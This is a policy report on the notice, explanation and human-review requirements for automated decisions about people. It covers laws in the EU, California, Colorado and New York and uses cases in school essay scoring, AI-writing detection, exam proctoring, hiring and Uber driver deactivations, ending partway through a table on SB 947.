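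The EU AI Act will add duties that apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses one of the Act's listed high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 lets a person request a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 26 applies to these systems from 2 December 2027, and people probably can't rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the same postponed classification of high-risk systems.

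California puts most of its detail before the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must give notice at or before the point when it collects the personal information. The notice has to cover:

- the rights to opt out and to get access to information, and the ban on retaliation;
- the categories of personal information that affect the output;
- the type of output, how the business uses it, and whether it is the only factor;
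- the role of any human reviewer;
- how the business will decide the case if the person opts out.

Colorado requires less notice before a decision and more after it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text of May 2026, a deployer can give the advance notice through a prominent public notice or link near the point of interaction. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and tell them how to request more information.

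| | Before the decision | Sent after a refusal | Available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Nothing about automation | Specific reasons, or the right to request them | Reasons, if the lender didn't include them, and the credit report |
| GDPR, solely automated decisions | Existence, logic and consequences | No separate letter | An explanation of how the organisation used the person's data |
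| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Use of a high-risk system, though the Act sets no exact time except for workplaces | No separate letter | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Detailed notice with any right to opt out | No separate letter | How the system processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used it |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Short public notice | The decision, the software's role and the person's rights | The system's name, version and developer, and the data it used |

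Colorado's arrangement looks more useful than California's for correcting mistakes, because a refused applicant receives the information without asking, when she has a reason to read it. But it arrives too late for her to avoid the software.

Businesses particularly dislike having to name their data sources. The October draft still required deployers to do so. Crenshaw objected that the draft presumed deployers knew where their vendors' data came from, and argued that categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" should be enough. *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, warns that naming specific sources could help people manipulate the data. That may be true of some fraud signals, but if a tenant-screening company has confused an applicant with a namesake, she needs the company's name to get the record corrected.

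### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether organisations obey such rules. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* lists what the notice must contain, including the characteristics the tool evaluates, the type and source of the data, and instructions for requesting an alternative process. The city's rules don't require employers to grant that request.

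For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers.

These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

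Employers can often place themselves outside the law because it applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, explains that an employer can properly treat itself as exempt if its managers play that role instead. But a manager can make the final decision without their own judgment predominating. In the American résumé-screening experiment, people made every final choice and still largely followed a biased recommendation.

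The audits that employers did publish mostly showed no bias under the 80% rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates. The researchers suspected that employers published favourable audits and withheld the rest. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers thought lawyers might advise a company that breaking the law was "less risky" than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit.

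A candidate may also learn little about a particular job from a favourable audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for allowing auditors to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool advances 40 men and 20 women. For office jobs, with the same numbers of applicants, it advances 20 men and 40 women. One group's rate is half the other's for each type of job, but the merged rate is 30% for both groups.

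Enforcement was weak too. New York State's Comptroller audited the city's consumer and worker protection department in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified very little non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. It also reports that most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint helpline never reached the department, and that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

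The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's office noted in a newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), that applicants often don't know AI is screening them. An employer that sends no notice therefore makes a complaint less likely. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complained.

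Colorado could run into the same problem, because only the attorney general can enforce its law. Crenshaw quotes the department's assurance that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, and a missing notice will rarely look egregious. But Colorado has one advantage over New York. If a manager reviews an applicant's score and makes a decision consistent with it, the score is presumed to have influenced the decision. To rebut that presumption, the employer needs evidence, such as an independent review, beyond the fact that the manager had the final say.

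### Do notices change what people do?

So few employers posted notices under Local Law 144 that it provides little evidence of how notices affect the people who receive them. Research on other kinds of disclosure gives some indication. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A general statement about automated decisions in a privacy policy probably gets few more readers. Applicants are more likely to read a refusal letter, because they have been waiting for it.

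René Kizilcec tested explanations on 103 students in an online course where classmates graded their work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. When the explanation also included the detailed grading data, their trust fell again.

Trust is a doubtful measure of whether notice works. If polite explanations persuade wrongly refused claimants to accept the result, the agency gets fewer appeals and corrects fewer mistakes. A better measure is whether notice leads wrongly refused people to appeal more often and rightly refused people to appeal less often. Direct evidence on this seems scarce.

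Giving refused claimants specific reasons could correct many more errors for less money, depending on who then appeals. In the benefits agency example, 10% of wrongly refused claimants and 5% of rightly refused ones appeal, and the agency corrects 160 errors for $33,000. If specific reasons changed those rates to 20% and 3%, the agency would receive 940 appeals instead of 1,100 and correct 320 errors for $28,200. But if they doubled both rates, it would correct the same 320 errors for $66,000. An agency could measure the effect by sending letters with and without specific reasons to random groups of refused claimants, then carefully deciding a sample of the files afresh to learn which refusals were wrong.

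### Too many notices

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". HR Dive reports that the bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, and to notify workers they disciplined or dismissed if a system had primarily made the decision. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

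That objection to advance notice is reasonable, since an employer might have to announce dozens of minor tools. It is weak against the second duty, which applies to decisions such as dismissal that few workers would consider innocuous.

CCIA made a similar argument in Colorado. It warned that long or numerous notices cause "severe notice fatigue" and make all disclosures less effective, but offered no data. A warehouse worker who got a notice with every weekly rota, or 52 a year, might well stop opening them. But the May text of Colorado's law already excludes routine scheduling unless it materially influences matters such as pay or access to a job. The remaining notices would mostly concern changes that workers have good reason to want to know about.

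CCIA proposed a short notice at the point of interaction, with a link to the details. This is sensible, and close to what Colorado's law requires before a decision. But CCIA also wanted website footer links and additions to privacy policies to count as conspicuous notice, and very few applicants would see those.

Consumer groups worry more about notices that people never receive. Kara Williams, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, testified in October that many of Colorado's draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The basic argument for broad notice duties is that people must know a decision was automated before they can contest it on that ground.

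This argument is only partly right. A tenant who learns that a landlord refused her over an eviction in 2023 can object that the eviction never happened, whether software or a clerk read the record. But she needs to know that software was used in order to use a right that applies only to automated decisions. Telling her takes one more sentence in a letter the landlord is already sending, so it adds very little to the number of notices.

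A notice that names the software involved can also help people other than its recipient. If a housing charity sees the same system and version number behind forty refusals, it has a reason to look for a common fault. Under Colorado's law, applicants get those details only if they ask, so the charity would first have to persuade its clients to request them.

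## What arrangements work for students?

Schools and universities use software to score essays, flag coursework that a chatbot may have written, monitor students during remote exams and rank applicants. An arrangement that suits one of these uses may not work for another, because the number of cases and the harm from a mistake vary greatly. A student given a wrong essay score often loses a few points that a second reader can restore, while a false accusation of cheating can delay a degree for months.

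### Essay scoring in Texas

Texas tests pupils from third grade (about age eight) to high school with the STAAR exams. Since December 2023, a program has scored most of their written answers in English. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the program is trained on answers scored by people to reproduce the score a person would give. At least 25% of the answers it scores then go to trained human scorers, whose score is final.

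The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million reading and writing answers. People scored 28% of them, without seeing the program's score, for one of three reasons:

| Why a person scored it | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| The program had low confidence, often because the answer fell between two scores | 1.59 million | 16.4% |
| Random selection | 0.93 million | 9.6% |
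| The answer or its score was unusual | 0.22 million | 2.3% |

The random group lets the state measure how well the program scores ordinary answers. On short answers, the program matched the human score 87% of the time, while two people agreed 85% of the time. Essays get up to six points for ideas and four for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The program matched the human score on each part only 49% to 61% of the time, but human scorers often disagreed about essays too. The company that built the program did this analysis.

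The program gave about a tenth of essays an automatic zero, and no human checks these scores. Most got a zero because they had eight words or fewer or copied at least 80% of their text from the exam paper. These rules are simple and probably right in most cases, but the random sample seems to leave these essays out, so it can't show how often the rules are wrong.

Money was the main reason for the change. The state estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million.

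### What rescoring shows

Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The agency charges the district $50 if the score doesn't rise, and it never lowers a score. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), districts had submitted about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests for rescoring by July 2025, and 28% of those submitted gained points.

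Dallas sent 5,420 tests to be rescored, and 35% of the scores rose. At the normal fee of $50 for each test whose score didn't rise, it would owe about $176,000, or $93 for each improved score. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing to passing, and some of them avoided a remedial class. Their principal thought few parents there would have risked the $50 themselves. The fee also looks high compared with the cost of scoring. If $20 million would pay people to score the seven million answers that only the program scored, each answer would cost less than $3.

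As with other appeals, a high success rate doesn't prove that the first scores were too harsh, because a second scorer who occasionally disagrees will raise some of them. In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against a group of districts that had sued the state partly over automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the program and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

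That is true of a single essay, but across thousands, the state's random sample can show whether the program is harsher than people, because it includes scores that people would have lowered. In spring 2024 the program gave third-graders' essays only 0.15 points less than people did for conventions and 0.06 points more for ideas. But in 2025, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent in, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. Ordinary disagreement seems unlikely to explain increases that large. The agency could help settle the matter by publishing the same comparison for 2025. It would be useful for 2026 too, when about half of third-graders scored zero on the essay and none scored nine or ten, according to Cave (2026), in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*.

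Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has had people rescore essays, without waiting for a request, when a student is within one point of the next performance level. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces STAAR. The change directs human time to essays where one point could change the student's performance level, and parents don't have to know about the procedure or risk a fee. It still misses a student who finished three points below the next level but whose essay deserved four more.

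Automated scoring can also go wrong on questions that ask for a typed word or phrase, which the essay program doesn't score. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on such questions after experts reviewed the answers. The experts could accept misspellings such as "ferst" for "first". The review corrected scores for students who had never appealed.

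Parents need to know whether a program or a person gave the final score, how many points their child got for each part of the essay, and how far the total was from the next level. They also need the essay itself and the rescoring deadline and fee. Texas Public Radio (2024) interviewed a critic who wanted score reports to show whether a computer had graded the essay, and adding that would cost almost nothing.

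### England's exam grades in 2020

A Texas scorer can reread an essay, but England had no exam answers to reread in 2020 because the government had cancelled school exams during the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to set the grades.

For larger classes, the model mostly did not use the teachers' predictions. It calculated a distribution of grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted it for the current pupils' past attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get it. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

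About 39% of A-level grades, or some 280,000, came out lower than teachers had predicted. Many predictions were generous, so not all of these grades were wrong, but appeals could do little to identify the ones that were. A school could point out faulty data, but a pupil's real objection was usually that the model had based her grade on other people's results, and she had no exam script to re-mark. Reviewing all 280,000 grades at 45 minutes each would have taken 210,000 hours, or about 131 years of one reviewer's time, and universities were filling their places within weeks.

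Four days after the results came out, the government gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. The share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%, so the remedy probably replaced many grades that were too low with grades that were too high.

A check before results day would have been more manageable. Reviewing the 25,000 or so grades that were at least two grades below the prediction would have taken under 19,000 hours, and checking even a few hundred would probably have exposed the problem with strong pupils at weak schools. Ofqual maintained that it was not making automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. The teachers did judge each pupil, but they couldn't change the grade the model produced.

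### When software says a chatbot wrote the essay

AI detectors estimate how much of a text a chatbot wrote. Their estimates don't show whether the student broke a rule, because many courses allow some use of AI. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) makes this point about figures from Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check coursework. A university that investigated every sign of AI would have to investigate half its coursework.

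At Australian Catholic University (ACU), lecturers refer suspected cheating to an academic integrity team. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing nearly 6,000 cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. It also said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence.

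These accounts are hard to reconcile. If 600 of the 6,000 cases had nothing to do with AI, and such cases made up half of the confirmed breaches, the university can't have confirmed more than about 1,200 breaches. It dismissed another 1,500 cases, so at least about 3,300 ended some other way. Either many students received something like an informal warning or, as the university says, the total is too high. The university won't disclose how many students it wrongly accused.

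In 2023, ACU's *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* sensibly warned staff about false positives and told them not to use the score as their only evidence. But Bergin found emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One student who asked for more evidence received a copy of their own essay without the highlighting.

A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on one. ACU has said it regrets the delays, and it switched the detector off in March 2025.

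People decided these cases, but they often had weak evidence and too little time. One letter to a student cited high volumes and a lack of staff. Yet even if the disputed total of 6,000 cases is right, spending an hour on each would take about four full-time employees for a year, so a university can afford to review every accusation properly before sending it.

**How often AI detectors are wrong.** The best-known figure comes from a 2023 Stanford study, cited in Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged over 61% of essays by non-native English writers but almost none by native writers. The study used only 91 second-language essays and didn't test Turnitin. Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on longer passages, while an open-source one wrongly flagged a large share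 of human writing.

The 61% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a particular product performs today, and so is a vendor's average. A university can run its own test on essays that its second-language students wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, since nearly every flag on those would be false.

In England and Wales, students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. The university should tell the student in writing what rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and share all the evidence, including the detector's report. The university can question the student about the essay, but should allow for how long ago they wrote it.

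In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one, a university gave an autistic student a mark of zero without properly considering the student's essay plans. The detection software had flagged an earlier essay by the same student, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

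Aformeziem describes another student who told a panel about using Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint, finding that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native writers. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

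A school with strong evidence may barely need a detector. In 2024 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to issue a preliminary injunction against a school that had punished a student over a history project. The document's revision history showed 52 minutes of work, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and the project cited books that didn't exist.

Students should learn before an assignment which uses of AI it allows and whether the university will run a detector. If the university then suspects a student, it should send them the passages the detector highlighted, the score, the other evidence and a date for a decision, and say whether it will withhold results until then. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that a request to discuss an essay isn't in itself an accusation. But Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI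 writing detection tool* says that students can't see the score or the report, so they can't respond to that evidence.

### Remote exams

Proctoring software records students through their webcams and flags events such as a second voice or a glance away from the screen. A lecturer or exam official is supposed to watch the recording and decide whether the student cheated. A student who is wrongly flagged can lose their exam result, and if it is a professional exam, this can delay their career.

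When California held its bar exam remotely in October 2020, the software flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 9,000 candidates. Reviewers dismissed most of the flags. Many universities didn't review the flags from their own exams. ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring in 2021 and said university staff had looked at only about 11% of flagged sessions.

The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a student didn't cheat. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues asked six of 30 volunteers to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. A 2022 study by Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that another product flagged students with darker skin more often. Newer products may do better, and a university can test this by asking volunteers to cheat in a mock exam.

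A person should watch every flagged clip before anyone accuses the student, because proctoring software can't determine why someone looked away. Reviewing 3,000 sessions at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. The software also shouldn't end an exam by itself, because a later apology doesn't restore the student's lost time.

Before the exam, students need to know what the software records, what triggers a flag and how to arrange an alternative. A student who has a tic, or a baby in the next room, has good reason to want one. If the software flags a student, the student should get the clip itself.

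### Admissions and scholarships

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin was an early user of admissions software. Its GRADE system learned from past decisions and estimated each PhD applicant's chance of admission. Its developers, Waters and Miikkulainen, reported in 2014 that GRADE had cut the number of full reviews by 71%, though a person still looked at every file. The department dropped GRADE in 2020 after critics objected that a model trained on past decisions could repeat the biases in those decisions.

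A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year or end up in a different career, and an appeal helps little because there is no rule for deciding who deserves a place. It makes more sense to have people read the applications before the university decides. Reading 20,000 applications for 15 minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or a dozen readers for about three months. Universities know months ahead when applications will arrive, and many charge a fee that could pay for the reading.

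Appeals work better for scholarships that follow a formula, because the student can check the inputs. In a sample letter from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, a student receives half her tuition, worth $16,850 in the first year. The letter lists the reasons as her income, her high school grades and "financial information contained in your bank statements". She would need the actual income figure and grade average to spot a mistake, such as a one-off insurance payment counted as income.

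Another sample letter rejects a school applicant partly because of inferences from social media. The applicant's family would need to know which accounts the school checked, in case one belongs to someone else.

### Which school uses does the law cover?

The EU AI Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned software that infers emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. A proctoring tool designed to detect nervousness from a student's face would therefore be illegal.

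Colorado's law covers decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities. It excludes classroom personalisation and routine academic administration unless they materially influence such a decision. The boundaries are still uncertain, and the table gives the most likely reading.

| Use | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay scoring | High-risk, including practice work that steers teaching | Covered if the score helps decide access to a school, course or award, but not for ordinary practice |
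| AI-writing detection | High-risk in a test, arguable for coursework | Probably covered if the case could lead to suspension or expulsion |
| Remote proctoring | High-risk | The same, though identity checks may count as fraud prevention, which the law excludes |
| Admissions and scholarships | Admissions are high-risk, but the list doesn't name scholarships | Covered |

American students also have rights under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funds. Parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, can inspect education records within 45 days of asking. They can also ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading records, and get a hearing if it refuses. A detector report or an exam recording that the school keeps in a student's file would probably count as a record.

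FERPA lets a student challenge only whether the school recorded a grade correctly, not whether an essay deserved that grade. In Colorado, a school under FERPA can meet the new duties through its existing record and appeal procedures, provided they offer a reasonable way to request reconsideration. A procedure that only corrects records would probably not be enough, so the school would also need something like a grade appeal, in which a person reads the essay again.

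### A teacher with 150 essays a week

Suppose a high school teacher has six hours a week to mark 150 essays, one from each student. Reading each essay for ten minutes would take 25 hours. In six hours she can give every essay less than two and a half minutes, or read 36 of them for the full ten minutes.

If a program drafts the scores and comments, the teacher could read the 12 essays whose scores are least certain and 18 others from a randomly ordered list that reaches every student within nine weeks. That leaves time for six students who ask her to review their essays. The students should know that a program gave the other scores and that asking for a reading is free. If the program is badly wrong about one essay in ten, she will find about 15 such errors on each pass through the list, which may be enough to notice a pattern such as the program marking down a particular dialect.

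This is acceptable for weekly practice, where a wrong score does little harm and students write another essay a week later, but not for an essay that decides the course grade. She can read all 150 of those essays in just over four weeks if she sets no weekly essays during that time, and she should decide each grade before she looks at the program's score.

She also has time to look into every suspicion of cheating. Suppose all her students are honest and a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays. Over a 36-week school year it would produce 54 false flags, or three every two weeks, and a ten-minute conversation about each would take her an average of 15 minutes a week. The false flags would affect the students more, since each student would have a 30% chance of getting at least one during the year if the errors fell at random. In practice the flags will probably fall repeatedly on the same few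 students, as they did on the autistic student in the OIA's case. Once she has cleared a student whose plain style sets off the detector, she should write that down and stop relying on the detector for that student.

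## What arrangements work for workers and job applicants?

Employers, like schools, use software for many routine judgements and a few that can seriously harm someone. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff receives 10,000 applications in a year for 100 jobs. It has to reject 9,900 people, and rejecting the wrong ones does the company little harm as long as the 100 it hires are good. Its software might also recommend a warning or dismissal for 60 employees, and anyone wrongly dismissed loses an income at once. A manager would need 180 hours to spend three hours on each of those 60 cases, compared with 30,000 hours to do the same for every application.

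### Applications that nobody reads

Many of the employers in *Recruitment rewired*, a study by the UK regulator, the ICO, probably let software decide whom to reject while believing that a person did. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, employers generally told hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and pick by hand who went to the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In one of its case studies, a manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager carries out the red rejections, the ICO classes them as solely automated.

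Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 applicants fail a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have the right to work in the country. The ICO doesn't count such fixed rules as automated decisions. The software scores the other 8,000, and recruiters read the 1,000 with the highest scores and invite 500 to interview. The remaining 7,000 are rejected on their scores alone. If the software misread a CV with a two-column layout and ranked the applicant 5,212th, recruiters won't find the mistake, however carefully they read the top 1,000.

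The ICO didn't audit the employers or look at outcomes for applicants, so its study doesn't show how many suitable people these practices kept out of a job. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

Under the ICO's guidance, employers can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that software is deciding and provide the legal safeguards. Reviewing 8,000 applications at ten minutes each would take the company 1,333 hours, which is less than one full-time job if applications arrive evenly through the year. But they often arrive together. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places in one annual drive for graduates and apprentices. Reading 8,000 of those within four weeks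 would take about ten recruiters doing nothing else.

Employers in the EU are less free to take the second choice, because Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated rejections only under an exception. The European Data Protection Board announced in November 2026, in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, that national regulators' joint enforcement action in 2027 would cover automated recruitment. The action will focus on Article 22 and candidates' right to access their data, and each national regulator can decide whether to take part.

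Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, from a company that sells privacy software, points out that a tool can determine outcomes just by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. An employer could then truthfully say that its software has never rejected anyone, so investigators will need to watch how recruiters use it.

### Reading some of the rejections

Having a recruiter read every application might not help applicants much. Recruiters who see the score first will often follow it, as participants in the American résumé-screening experiment did even when the recommendations were biased.

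The company would probably learn more by having recruiters read a random 300 of the 7,000 unread applications without seeing the scores, which would take 50 hours. If they would have interviewed 15 of the 300, the best estimate is that the software hid 350 people worth interviewing, and the true number is probably between about 210 and 570. Recruiters also disagree with one another, so the company should mix in some applications from people it did invite. If the recruiters would turn down half of the invited applicants too, the problem lies partly in how the company defines a good candidate.

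The employer should also compare how often the software passes men and women, or older and younger applicants. Only a few of the employers that spoke to the ICO regularly checked their outcomes for bias.

In the UK, a company could combine this sample with the legal safeguards and let software decide the rest, unless the decisions use specially protected data. In the EU, it would still need an exception for applications rejected without a person reading them. An employer with 40 applicants can avoid the problem because one recruiter can read all the applications in under seven hours.

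### Uber's deactivated drivers

The number of dismissals is rarely a good reason to skip human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from work between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about these automated decisions. It has since stopped the violations.

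The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The French regulator, the CNIL, also worked on it. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying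 that it "no longer" automates permanent deactivations, which would imply that it once did, though this may just be a loose paraphrase. The authority had not published its full decision by early September, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), so outsiders had little evidence with which to check either account.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. For scale, Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of the violations behind an earlier Dutch fine, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*.

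The figure of 126 supports Uber's argument about the size of the fine but weakens any argument that software had to make the decisions. At three hours each, 126 investigations would take 378 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time reviewer's year. With so few cases, Uber would struggle to rely on Article 22's contract exception, though Kaamel notes that the authority didn't say in its announcement whether Uber tried to. If people did review every permanent deactivation, as Uber maintains, the company should be able to produce their notes.

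The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on the number of drivers. PPC Land (2026) calculates that it came to about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Dividing the fine by 126 to get about €6.5 million per driver is therefore misleading. That figure also leaves out the other years and all the fraud suspensions, which the authority hasn't counted publicly.

Temporary suspensions are a harder case, because a company may want to act before anyone can investigate. Suppose a driver earns €120 a day and a person can look at the file within two days. Suspending an honest driver in the meantime costs them €240. Leaving a dishonest driver on the road might cost passengers €30 in needless detours, which the company could refund. If both losses count equally, suspending first does more harm than waiting whenever more than about one suspicion in nine is wrong. But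 if a passenger reports an assault, the company should suspend the driver immediately and have someone look at the case the same day.

EU law now goes further than Article 22 for platform work. Kaamel explains that the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A worker who asks for a review should normally get a written answer within two weeks.

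### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

California has a weaker version for employees. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025, but signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal, not hiring. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has four main requirements:

- An employer must not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone.
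- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. It can't use the output if that person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
- When it tells the employee about such a decision, it must also state in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom to contact.
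- If the employee asks, it must give a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.

The notice doesn't have to give reasons, and the law creates no right to a second review. After the employer has decided, an employee has to ask for the data description and work out from it what might be wrong.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more. As introduced, it called for "independent verification", according to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes a summer version that required an independent investigation. The final corroboration rule doesn't use the word "independent". According to digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier drafts also gave workers a copy of their most recent 12 months of data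 and, at one stage, a right to sue for damages.

Those drafts also covered "deactivation" and used the term "workers", whereas the final duties concern employees. A driver whom California law treats as an independent contractor would probably fall outside them, so a deactivation like those in the Dutch case might not be covered. The word "deactivation" remains in one clause about the burden of proof, apparently by oversight, and a lawyer for drivers could try to use it to argue that the duties cover them.

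The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The civil penalty is $500 per violation. CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, says in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the Labor Commissioner could also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would matter much more to most employers than the penalty.

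### Can the machine's own data corroborate its output?

*No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, asks how much of a decision is still human when the person checking the machine relies on its numbers. It describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

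The concern raised in the blog applies to the final text of SB 947, which lets the reviewer use the data behind the output "or" other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to review these other sources. That is sensible advice, but the statute makes these sources optional.

How much this matters depends on what went wrong. For example, a warehouse system might recommend dismissing a woman because she fell 30% short of her picking target for three weeks, and a manager might check only the scanner records.

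| Why her rate looked low | Would the scanner records show it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| The software credited some of her scans to a colleague | Probably, if the manager opens the individual scans and not just the rate | The colleague's records |
| Her scanner kept losing its connection | Perhaps, as unexplained gaps | Maintenance records |
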